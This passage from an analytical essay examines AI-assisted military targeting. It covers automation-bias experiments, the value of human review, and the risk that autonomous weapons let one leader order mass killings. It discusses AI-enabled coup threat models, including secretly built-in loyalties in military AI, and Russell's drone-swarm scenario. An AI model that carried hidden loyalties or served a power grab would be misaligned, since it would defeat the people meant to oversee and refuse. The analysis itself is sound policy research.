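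The curve counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it measures reliance rather than automation bias. Another result is more direct evidence that knowledge helps. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with little AI background were correct in about 50% of the changes they made on an algorithm's advice, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. Skill at the task also reduced reliance. With AI advice, people who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

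Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main comparison used only rounds with AI advice in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
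| Rounds with AI advice analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Predicted rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change answer when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The rates of 3.9% and 9.0% make automation bias look rarer than it was, because they are shares of all rounds with AI advice. In about half of those rounds the advice was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. When the advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model predicts that cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. These rates still understate how often people gave up a correct answer, because they include participants whose first answer was already wrong. Cadets did much better than the public on both measures.

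The 45% rates of "algorithm aversion" are more misleading. If the advice was right in about half of the rounds, the public received correct advice in roughly 796 rounds and "rejected" it in 718 of them, or 90%. The cadets' share is 89%. It is hard to believe that people distrusted correct advice that often. The count apparently includes everyone who kept their first answer, even if it already agreed with the advice. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that cadets followed wrong advice less often, but it doesn't establish how common algorithm aversion was or whether it was more common than automation bias.

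The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when they read that the adviser, whether a person or an algorithm, had been thoroughly tested. That description made almost no difference to comparable members of the public. A good reviewer should respond as the cadets did if the description is accurate, but in an armed force it may come from the people who want the system used.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment can't establish this because it did not randomly assign people to attend West Point. AI background also did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for whether someone was a cadet or a member of the public. The cadets were much better at the task, answering 77% of practice questions correctly, compared with 52% for the public and 50% expected from guessing.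 The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but people who are almost guessing have good reason to listen to any adviser.

The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and many people became much more familiar with AI in between. The cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit, and 293 of the 529 invited did not complete the survey. The cadets were about 22 years old, had not yet commanded troops, and knew that nobody would die if they misidentified an aircraft.

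The experiment also differed from real targeting in that the advice was right only about half the time and participants never learned how reliable it was. It therefore measured how people respond to an unfamiliar system. An officer who has seen hundreds of correct recommendations could become complacent and behave quite differently.

### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tried to make the consequences feel more serious by showing participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction caused by a drone strike. Each participant then flew 12 simulated drone missions. On each mission, eight aerial images appeared for 0.65 seconds each, each with a symbol marking the place as occupied by enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the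 participant had to remember what the symbol was.

A robot then agreed or disagreed with the participant's answer. It had told the participant that it could make mistakes and that the final decisions were theirs. It didn't actually process the images, and it disagreed with half of the participant's answers regardless of whether they were right. The participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

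| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 American adults, online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed decision on firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, participants would have been more accurate if they had tossed a coin after each disagreement. The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed 65.1% of their identifications with a version that looked like a machine and gave its opinions in a text box, and 67.9% with a talking humanoid. This matters because targeting software usually looks more like the text box.

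These reversals were understandable to a degree. The participants were unsure of their memories and rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100. In the second experiment, they also thought that the robot was better at the task than they were. Deferring to the robot would have been sensible if it really had been more capable, but they had no good evidence that it was, because they never learned which answers were correct. A targeting officer who never hears whether the people killed were fighters also lacks good evidence that the machine is more capable.

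Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. This suggests that a reluctance to kill offers some protection against wrong advice to strike. But real officers may not feel the same reluctance, especially soon after an attack on their own country. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real procedures for detecting threats. The study is strong evidence that uncertain people readily defer to an AI adviser, but its percentages do not estimate how often a trained analyst would do so.

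The study had no human adviser, so it can't show whether people defer more to machines than to one another. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues made that comparison in *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), with 62 American military cadets. The cadets trained for three months in a realistic command-centre simulation, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. They then faced a hypothetical wartime choice on a five-point scale. One end was sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians, and the other was sacrificing all the civilians to save the soldiers.

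When their assistant recommended sacrificing the civilians to minimise total deaths, 49% of the cadets with a robot assistant and 48% of those with a human one changed their answers. When the assistant then recommended protecting the civilians, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers changed them again. About half of the 30 returned to their original answers.

The near-identical rates suggest that people defer to advice in general, not only to machines. But with groups this small, a real difference of 20 percentage points could easily go unnoticed. Some cadets may also have changed their answers because they were asked the same question three times. The result is still a problem for review, because a reviewer whose answer depends on which recommendation came last adds little judgement of their own.

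Research on people's attitudes to military AI is more reassuring. Kahn and colleagues cite surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which American military respondents trusted AI in theory but had conservative views about its proper use and oversight. These answers may not predict what people do late in a long shift, when the machine's recommendation conflicts with their own judgement.

### How much a reviewer improves the result

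A reviewer can reduce the number of mistaken strikes only by rejecting wrong recommendations, and can reduce the share of strikes that are mistaken only by rejecting wrong recommendations at a higher rate than right ones. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *m* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer approves and *k* the share of right ones that the reviewer approves, then:

share of approved strikes that are wrong = *em* / (*em* + (1 − *e*)*k*)

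In an invented example, software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A deferential reviewer approves 882 of the right ones and 90 of the wrong ones. An attentive reviewer also approves 882 of the right ones but only 50 of the wrong ones. A third reviewer distrusts the software and rejects half of its recommendations at random.

| | No review | Deferential | Attentive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
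| Wrong strikes approved | 100 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Right strikes approved | 900 | 882 | 882 | 450 |
| Share of approved strikes that are wrong | 10% | 9.3% | 5.4% | 10% |

The deferential reviewer has looked at every recommendation and rejected 28, so a log would show that the reviewer sometimes refuses. But the error rate has fallen only slightly, from 10% to 9.3%. Eighteen of the 28 refusals were mistakes, and a commander who investigated them might well tell the reviewer to refuse less often.

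The random reviewer prevents as many strikes on wrongly marked people as the attentive one, but also rejects 432 more valid targets. An armed force would probably not tolerate the random reviewer for long, and the strikes that reviewer approved would be no more accurate than the software's recommendations. A high refusal rate alone is therefore poor evidence of good judgement.

### Measures that researchers have tested

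One promising measure is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. The system might make people deliberate before it shows its recommendation, or show it only when asked. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which such designs reduced overreliance on AI. The task was planning healthy meals, so we don't know how well these designs would work in targeting, where people may be tired, frightened or under orders to hurry.

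Making people answer before they see the advice does not by itself stop them from deferring to it. Participants in all of the experiments above answered first, and Holbrook's participants still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. They might have deferred even more without a first answer, but none of these experiments compared the two arrangements. A first answer is also useful as a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice.

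Explaining a machine's recommendation can help or harm a reviewer's judgement. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A score with three plausible reasons could therefore be more dangerous than a score alone if the reviewer can't check the reasons.

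Telling people how thoroughly a system has been tested has a small effect. In Horowitz and Kahn's full sample, people who read that the AI adviser had undergone extensive testing changed their answers more often, by just under two percentage points. People who generally distrusted AI paid less attention to the description. Such statements might work better if they covered the case at hand, for instance by warning that the system often fails in bad weather.

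The best evidence here on training is the difference between cadets and the public, which could have other causes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards for users, consistent interfaces and regular reviews of policy. These are sensible responses to the accidents they studied, but they do not come from experiments. After the Vincennes disaster, Crowe recommended examining a way to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Such a display would have addressed one known weakness, but it might not have changed the minds of a crew already convinced that it was under attack.

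Experience with cars suggests that alerts have limited effect. The driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles and added more prominent alerts through a software update. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that users could easily ignore the update's instructions. In April 2024, the American road-safety regulator opened an investigation that covered the update.

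## One leader ordering strikes on many people

Human approval can catch mistakes, but it can also stop strikes on people the leader really does want dead. Even an officer who accepts almost everything the software recommends might refuse to approve a list of opposition politicians. Better software would not protect those politicians, who would need someone to refuse the order.

A leader who wanted to kill 10,000 particular people has always needed others to find them, plan the attacks and carry them out. If software finds the people and machines carry out the attacks, the leader needs the agreement of fewer analysts, officers and crews, so fewer people are in a position to refuse. BBC Radio 4's *Rutherford and Fry on Living with AI* describes the extreme case, in which a "despotic leader" programmes a swarm of drones to kill a set of identified people at the push of a button.

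For one leader to order strikes on many people without relying on analysts or pilots, both target identification and the strikes themselves must be automated. Lavender reduced the need for analysts in Gaza, but pilots still flew the aircraft that bombed the houses. Autonomous drones would replace the pilots, but without software like Lavender, somebody would still have to compile the list of targets. The software doesn't have to be very accurate, because a leader who wants to frighten a population may not mind much if the strikes also kill some loyal supporters.

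### Who has raised the concern

In *Robots in war*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2016) compared autonomous weapons with Kalashnikov rifles. A million rifles can kill many people only if a million soldiers carry them, with practically a whole state supporting those soldiers, whereas a million autonomous weapons need "just a few people to acquire and program them". Russell mainly feared that this would shift power from states to terrorists and criminal groups. He mentioned repression in only one sentence, saying that the weapons are well suited to it because they are immune to bribery and pleas for mercy.

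Stuart Russell's 2022 essay *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes how one person might use autonomous weapons to kill many people, though he calls the scenario speculative. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive, and a shipping container could hold a million of these quadcopters. None would need its own supervisor, so whoever controlled them could send them all at once. They could kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of a religious group.

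He adds that a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough by military standards, and that an attacker worried about failure could send three. If the failures are unrelated, at least one will work 99.2% of the time. However, if the software has marked the wrong man, sending three only makes him more likely to die.

Russell's "few people" leaves out those who build, transport, charge and arm the weapons. If one technician could look after 1,000 drones (an invented figure), a force of 10 million would need 10,000 technicians. But they would do most of their work before the leader ordered any attack, and they wouldn't need to know who the targets were. So the number of people who can refuse a particular order may fall much faster than the number the force employs.

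Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that today's autocracies are limited "by the need to have humans carry out their orders", because there is often a limit to how inhumane people are willing to be. He fears that AI surveillance could produce a complete list of those who disagree with a government, including people who never said so, and that autonomous drones could then suppress them. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the gravest danger. He ranks democracies next, because a tool that needs few operators could bypass the safeguards that stop an army from turning on its own population.

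The following month, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, Amodei asked who could say no to someone with an army of 10 million drones. Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) summarises his argument as a point about soldiers who can question unlawful commands. In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he says more broadly that military accountability assumes "a human uses their common sense". He also says he does not categorically oppose fully autonomous weapons, because democracies may need them if their adversaries have them.

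*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, develops the idea furthest. It argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, but that advanced AI could replace these people with systems loyal to one person. A head of state might openly have military systems built to obey him. Someone might secretly build a loyalty into systems that other people believe they control, or a small group might keep the most capable AI for itself.

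The paper is about seizing power, and killing a list of people is only one way to do that. It also assumes AI far more capable than a program that scores phone records. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson begins with how people stage coups without AI. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of the way, so a leader might need to automate only a small part of the armed forces.

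### Stopping the whole order or only one strike

How much protection refusals provide depends on what each refusal can stop. Suppose that *n* people must all agree before an order goes ahead, and that each refuses independently with probability *q*:

P(order goes ahead) = (1 − *q*)^*n*

If each person has a 5% chance of refusing, the order goes ahead 90% of the time with two people, 36% with twenty, and almost never with a hundred.

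Now suppose that a leader orders 1,000 strikes and a separate crew is assigned to each. A crew that refuses stops only its own strike. If each crew has the same 5% chance of refusing, some will almost certainly refuse, but about 950 strikes will still go ahead. With 10,000 strikes and 10,000 crews, about 9,500 will go ahead.

Replacing all the crews with obedient machines would raise that share from 95% to 100%. This would matter a great deal to the other 5%, but it is a small change compared with cutting the number of people who can veto the whole order from twenty to two. The concern about a single leader is therefore strongest where automation removes people who could block the whole order.

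Few people in armed forces can veto a strike, since most analysts and lawyers can only try to persuade a commander. When 20 soldiers using Maven matched a staff of more than 2,000, probably very few of the roughly 1,980 other staff had a veto. But a staff that size is hard to keep quiet, and someone who can't stop an order may still delay it, tell a journalist or warn a person on the list. The formula leaves out these possibilities.

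It also assumes that people decide independently. Officers in one headquarters read the same intelligence, have the same training and fear the same punishment. If either all of them refuse or none do, the order goes ahead 95% of the time, however many officers it needs. The effect is smaller if their decisions are only partly linked. Suppose that half of such orders look routine and nobody refuses them, while each officer has a 10% chance of refusing the other half. Each officer still refuses 5% of orders on average, but an order that needs twenty officers goes ahead 56% of the time, compared with 36% if they decided independently.

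When each crew can stop only its own strike, thinking alike doesn't change the average number of refusals, but it makes them happen together. In most cases every crew obeys, and once in a while all of them refuse, which is a mutiny. Replacing the crews with machines would remove that small chance of mutiny, which a leader planning a massacre may fear more than a steady trickle of refusals because it could end his rule.

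Engineers could build machines that refuse some orders, and *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends military systems that obey the law rather than any single person. But a million drones running the same software will all refuse an order or all obey it, so together they provide only one veto. A leader who controls the software could remove that veto with an update.

A leader can also dismiss people who refuse. The table shows the chance that the whole order goes ahead if refusals are final, and if the leader can replace each person who refuses, but only once.

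| People who must agree | 5% refuse, no replacement | 5% refuse, one replacement each | 30% refuse, no replacement | 30% refuse, one replacement each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 99.5% | 49% | 83% |
| 5 | 77% | 99% | 17% | 62% |
| 20 | 36% | 95% | 0.1% | 15% |

At a 5% refusal rate, one round of replacements undoes nearly all the protection that twenty people provide. The leader will probably do better than the table shows, because he can choose replacements who are likely to obey. But replacing people takes time, and the delay can let others find out.

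### What happened when people refused

In May 1989, Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite Chinese force, which put him in a better position than almost anyone to obstruct an order. His superiors told him to send 15,000 soldiers to impose martial law on Beijing, where students were leading huge protests for democracy, and he refused. *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (New York Times, 2025) describes a leaked six-hour video of his court-martial, which made many of the details public for the first time.

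General Xu Qinxian refused the order partly for the practical reason that the students were mixed in with the public, as he argued in Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). He also hoped to avoid bloodshed and did not want to become "a sinner in history", as quoted in Newser's *Secret Trial Video Shows General Who Balked Over Tiananmen* (2025). Xu exercised full human judgement because he weighed what the order would do to the people in the streets and had enough authority for his refusal to be noticed.

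Xu's refusal did not save the protesters. His superiors dismissed him, and about two weeks later the army entered the capital and fired on civilians, as NTD's *Rare Video Emerges of Chinese General's Secret Trial for Defying Tiananmen Orders* recounts. The 38th Group Army took part under other officers. Xu went to prison for five years, which *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen's protesters* calls relatively lenient. He could refuse to take part himself, but he could not veto the use of his army, because his superiors could replace him.

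Refusals have worked better when they spread. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and prepared to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit and several army commanders refused to take part, and the coup collapsed on its third day. The plotters had too little time and too few loyal troops to easily replace the people who refused. A leader who could order a few thousand drones to attack might not have needed to replace them.

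How often people refuse is harder to establish. In Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), an experimenter told 40 men to give another man a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake, but the men were not supposed to know that. Twenty-six continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

The 35% refusal rate in Milgram's experiment could provide a great deal of protection, although people usually cite the result as evidence of obedience. If five people like his participants each had a veto over a whole order, at least one of them would stop it 88% of the time. In the laboratory, each man could stop only his own shocks, so about two-thirds of the supposed victims got the full series.

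In one of Milgram's later variations, two other people, secretly working for him, refused to go on, and only four of 40 participants continued to the end. In another, someone else gave the electric shocks while the participant did a supporting task, and 37 of 40 continued. An analyst who adds a name to a database also does a supporting task, so this result suggests that dividing the work into small parts makes refusal less likely, even before machines replace anyone.

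These experiments are a rough guide at best. Some participants suspected that the shocks were fake, and a 2020 analysis of Milgram's archives by Gina Perry and colleagues found that those who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. On the other hand, participants did not risk prison for refusing, as soldiers can.

Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) examines killings by Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of nearly 500 mostly middle-aged men. In July 1942 its commander, Wilhelm Trapp, told them to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a Polish village. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward. Browning estimates that another 10% to 20% of those assigned to the firing squads dropped out later by asking for other duties or slipping away. The rest shot about 1,500 people that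 day.

A single refusal would have saved the village if each policeman had held a veto, but Trapp could excuse a dozen men because he had hundreds of others. Browning found no documented case in which a German who refused to kill unarmed civilians suffered severe punishment, so fear of punishment alone doesn't explain why so few stepped forward to be excused. Many of the men did not want to look weak or to leave the shooting to their comrades.

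In September 2003, 27 Israeli air force pilots, including reservists, publicly refused to attack Palestinian population centres. The air force grounded those still flying and continued its campaign of targeted killings. Six months later, an Israeli helicopter strike killed Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas.

People in an armed force can also try to stop killings that nobody asked them to take part in. In March 1968, American soldiers were killing hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam when Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of fleeing civilians. He told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked the civilians, and he had about ten people flown to safety. His radio reports helped bring about an order to stop the killing. An estimate of refusal rates wouldn't count what Thompson did, because he wasn't refusing an order. If only machines carried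 out an attack, no one would be there to see what was happening and intervene as he did.

The historical evidence therefore gives Amodei's premise limited support. Leaders have sometimes failed because people refused their orders, but more often they found enough people who would obey. Refusal may matter most when leaders expect it from their officers and so never give the order, but nobody can count those cases.

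### How American officials approved named targets

During the Obama years, American officials used a slower process to choose people for drone strikes. In *Secret ‘Kill List’ Proves a Test of Obama’s Principles and Will* (2012), Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported that more than 100 national security officials met by secure video link every week or so to go through the biographies of terrorism suspects and recommend names. President Barack Obama then approved every strike in Yemen and Somalia, and the riskier ones in Pakistan.

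In 2013, Obama issued guidance that set out a formal procedure for strikes outside areas of active hostilities. The agency that wanted to add someone to the target list compiled a profile, and its lawyers reviewed it. Officials from other agencies then examined the case. If the agency heads could not agree, or if the target was an American citizen, the president decided.

This process concentrated authority in one person but required many people to look at each name, almost the reverse of the list approval reported in Gaza. An official at another agency might know that a suspect had changed sides, or doubt that he was important enough to kill.

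But the president could overrule any of the hundred participants, who all worked for the same government and drew much of what they knew from the same intelligence. They could still put an objection on record, force a discussion and, if they were unhappy enough, talk to reporters. The guidance was also only presidential policy, and President Donald Trump replaced it in 2017.

The careful review of names did not cover many of the people the strikes killed. In Pakistan, the CIA also carried out signature strikes, which it could order without knowing the targets' names. In January 2015, one of these strikes killed two hostages held by al-Qaeda, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The CIA had not known they were there.

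The process also protected people because it was slow. If a committee spent ten minutes on each of the 37,000 people whom Lavender marked at its peak, it would need more than 6,000 hours, or about three years of 40-hour weeks. To kill that many people quickly, a president would have had to abolish the meeting or make it a formality, and a hundred officials would have noticed.

### Arguments against the concern

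One objection is that leaders have never needed AI to kill on a huge scale. Browning calculates that Reserve Police Battalion 101, with fewer than 500 men, shot at least 38,000 Jews and put 45,000 more on trains to the Treblinka death camp. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed mostly with machetes and clubs murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days.

This is a strong reply to the view that soldiers' consciences reliably prevent massacres, but a weaker one to the claim that automation would make massacres easier. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the killing in Rwanda. The organisers had to recruit them, partly through radio propaganda, and the preparations gave outsiders warnings they could have acted on. A leader with enough autonomous weapons could carry out a massacre without that recruitment.

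Leaders have also killed selectively without AI. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces separated Bosniak men and boys from the women at Srebrenica and murdered more than 7,000 of them. Dražen Erdemović, one of the soldiers, told a United Nations tribunal that when he first refused to shoot, his comrades said he could line up with the prisoners. He estimated that he killed about 70 people. Later that day he refused to kill another 500 men in a nearby town, and soldiers from a different unit killed them. Those 500 men would still have died if machines had done the killing, but it might not have been necessary to threaten any soldiers.

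Alex Leveringhaus, a political theorist quoted in the University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military*, questions whether the weapons would be as powerful as Russell expects. He says it is unclear whether small autonomous weapons are on a par with weapons of mass destruction, and that any weapon can be abused. But a rifle still needs someone willing to fire it, and the concern is that autonomous weapons would let a single leader order strikes without needing such a person.

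In December 2017, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, made a more practical objection to *Slaughterbots*, a short film that Russell helped make about tiny drones that hunt people. He argued that armed forces would develop defences and that simple netting can stop cheap drones. Russell and three co-authors replied, and Scharre answered them in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018). His objection is most persuasive for attacks on a country with a capable army, and less so when a government attacks its own people, because that government controls the army and can confiscate defences such as netting.

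Another reply is that central approval can make responsibility clearer. If a president personally approves a list of names, everyone knows whose decision it was, whereas hundreds of people who each contribute a little can blame one another. This is an advantage of the Obama process over one in which a single officer adds 1,200 people to a tracking program in a day. But it depends on records that other people can read, unlike the Pentagon's unreleased findings on Minab. It also depends on institutions that can punish the leader, and courts may be unable to do that if the leader no longer needs the army's consent.

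Selective strikes might also replace indiscriminate ones. A leader who can kill 1,000 enemy fighters one at a time has less reason to shell the city where they live, which would spare some civilians. Russell answers that this assumes armies would use autonomous weapons on the same occasions and against the same people as existing weapons, like assuming that generals would fire cruise missiles only where they once threw spears. If each selective strike kills one civilian and each shelling would have killed ten, more civilians die in total once there are more than ten selective strikes for every shelling they replace.

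He also finds the humanitarian case inconsistent. Its supporters say that well-trained soldiers break the rules so often that robots would do better, yet they assume that dictators would keep their robots within the rules. Selectivity is itself dangerous if the leader chooses victims by religion or politics. Bombing a city to kill its dissidents would also kill a ruler's supporters and destroy property he wants. Selective weapons could let the ruler avoid both.

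Obedient machines could also prevent some abuses. Soldiers sometimes murder, rape or loot against orders, and generals sometimes overthrow elected governments. A lawful leader whose machines follow the law would face less risk of either. But this benefit depends on who controls the machines, and control could pass to someone much worse at the next election or after a coup.

### What exists and what is forecast

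Much of the finding half of the scenario already exists. The attacking half is mostly a forecast.

| Part of the scenario | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Software that scores a whole population and produces a list of people | Reported in use in Gaza |
| One decision that covers thousands of people on a list | Reported in Gaza |
| Drones in very large numbers | In use in Ukraine, mostly with human pilots |
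| Weapons that select and attack without further approval | In use against missiles; use against people disputed |
| Swarms that find and kill thousands of identified people | Forecast |
| An armed force that one person can operate alone | Forecast |

Russell and Amodei appear to disagree about whether weapons that attack without further approval already exist. In 2022, Russell said in Issues in Science and Technology that fully autonomous weapons were a reality, citing the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone the size of a dinner plate. According to a 2021 United Nations report, drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons were coming but had not yet arrived.

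Part of the difference is about definitions, since a broad definition covers some long-established air-defence guns. The Libyan case is weaker evidence than Russell suggests. The UN report described the Kargu-2 as able to attack without a data link to its operator, but it did not establish that one had chosen and killed a person in that way. The claims about Russia's V2U drone do not establish this either.

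The supply of drones is no longer the main obstacle to striking many people. Ukraine says it made more than two million drones in 2024, most of them small and cheap. A typical small attack drone still needs a pilot, which limits how many a force can use at once, and the pilot can refuse to steer it into a person.

Finding thousands of particular people with small drones is much harder than flying the drones in formation. Russell noted in a 2022 essay that displays with more than 3,000 coordinated quadcopters had become routine at corporate events. Those drones fly in open air to positions planned in advance. To kill a named person, a drone would have to know roughly where he was, get into the building and recognise him, perhaps while somebody was jamming its signals. Israel's tracking programs struggled to locate people even with access to Gaza's phone network.

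But a leader could become dangerous in this way long before anyone solves these problems. A leader who needs 50 loyal drone pilots and a few officers has far fewer people to persuade than one who needs a division of soldiers. The pilots could still refuse, but a leader who needs so few can choose them carefully.

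## Whether it matters morally that a human decides

An army could bomb a fighter whom it may lawfully attack in either of two ways, using the same accurate evidence and killing the same neighbour. In the first, an officer studies the file for an hour, thinks about the neighbour and gives the order. In the second, software processes the evidence under rules that commanders and lawyers wrote months earlier, and launches the bomb without a person approving the strike. If the second strike is worse, the reason can't be that software makes mistakes or kills more people, because both strikes hit the intended target and kill the same two people.

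The example leaves out most of what makes AI targeting dangerous in practice, including bad data and the loss of people who might refuse a leader's order. Those dangers concern results, and better technology or rules could reduce some of them. Anyone who thinks the second strike is worse needs a deontological argument, which says that an act can be wrong whatever its results. If such an argument works, it applies even to a perfect machine.

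### Dignity

Many opponents of autonomous weapons say that a machine's decision to kill violates the victim's dignity. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, starts from the premise that killing is legitimate only if a person has made an informed and considered decision to take that life. Machines can't make such decisions, he argues, because applying the law of war takes interpretation and compassion, which nobody can reduce to programmed rules. He concludes that states have a duty not to let machines start an attack. Asaro considers it an empirical question whether a machine could perform acceptably, and argues that even if it could, this would not settle whether it ought to make the decision.

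His model is the courtroom. A defendant has a right to question the rules and to appeal to another person's understanding, so a program would deny the defendant something even if it returned the same verdicts as a good judge. But the comparison doesn't fit ordinary combat well. The law of war doesn't entitle soldiers asleep in a barracks to a hearing before the enemy bombs it. Even if an officer's decision gives the man in the first strike something, it gives him much less than a trial would.

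Heyns (2017), a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, objected to what he called death by algorithm. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) quotes his argument that the target of a machine has "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". The words "futile or not" mean that the target loses something even if the appeal would have failed. But the man in the first strike had no such avenue either, because he didn't know that an officer was reading his file.

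Another version relies on Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat people as mere objects. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, quotes Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who argue that letting a programmed machine "decide" to kill a human abandons the concept of human dignity. The obvious reply is that a machine doesn't treat anyone as anything. The people who wrote its rules might have treated the man as an object, or they might have worked hard to make them protect people like his neighbour, but either way they can't have considered the man in particular.

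The absence of a human decision is central to the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016). Sparrow concedes that the case for autonomous targeting is stronger than most critics allow, but he still defends the intuition against it. Following Thomas Nagel, he holds that even enemies in war owe each other a minimal relationship between persons, in which whoever attacks you has decided to do so and could in principle tell you why. A bomber crew barely meets this standard. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, nobody has decided that this person should die. Sparrow adds that respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating a corpse is disrespectful even though the dead person feels nothing, and what counts as mutilation varies between cultures.

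Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied that a cruise missile conveys no more respect than a robot does, so the objection does not distinguish autonomous weapons from accepted ones. They also thought that if sending robots would kill fewer civilians than sending soldiers, respect for people would favour sending the robots. The appeal to convention is also a problem for the objection, because conventions change. If people got used to autonomous weapons, this part of the objection would weaken, although nothing about the killing would have improved.

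Some writers share the unease about autonomous weapons but doubt that dignity explains it. Amanda Sharkey (2018), a computer scientist, concludes that such weapons can offend dignity in several senses of the word, but that other weapons and technologies do too. She advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone. Closer To Truth's *Non-Conscious on Conscious Violence* argues that the problem with sending things without consciousness to kill conscious beings is that it undermines norms, and denies that it necessarily violates anyone's dignity.

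The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) raises the practical problem that violations of dignity would often be invisible. Relatives of people killed in a bombed house couldn't tell whether a human or a machine had decided on the strike. That makes a rule hard to enforce, but it doesn't show that nothing wrong happened. A doctor who secretly photographs an unconscious patient wrongs her even if nobody finds out. The article also notes that China's written submissions to the United Nations experts on these weapons included essentially all the standard objections except dignity, which some people regard as a Western and individualistic idea.

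The dignity arguments are therefore right that the two strikes differ, because someone considered the man before the first one. They are less convincing on why this should matter so much to him, when he could neither know about it nor respond to it.

### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015 Purves, Jenkins and Bradley Strawser shifted attention from the victim's dignity to the motives of whoever does the killing. They imagine a racist who joins an army fighting a just war because he wants to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group. He obeys every rule and shoots only lawful targets. Most people would still object to sending him, and would have similar doubts about a sociopath who followed the rules without caring why they exist. The philosophers conclude that it matters whether those who kill in war act for the right reasons, which a machine can't do because it doesn't act for reasons at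 all.

They call this a *pro tanto* objection, meaning it always counts against using the machine but other considerations can outweigh it. If autonomous weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers, it might be right to use them anyway.

A critic can reply that the relevant reasons belong to the people who use the weapon. In *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022), which Renic and Schwarz discuss, Deane-Peter Baker argues that autonomous weapons carry out the intentions of those who employ them. Heller (2023), an international lawyer, says similarly that the machines don't decide anything and only execute rules people have programmed. On this view, the commander in the second strike had the right reasons when approving the rules, and nobody expects a bomb to have reasons. Renic and Schwarz call this true but incomplete. The people who set up a system that learns from data can't know in advance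 whom it will select, so their reasons apply to a type of person rather than to the particular person selected.

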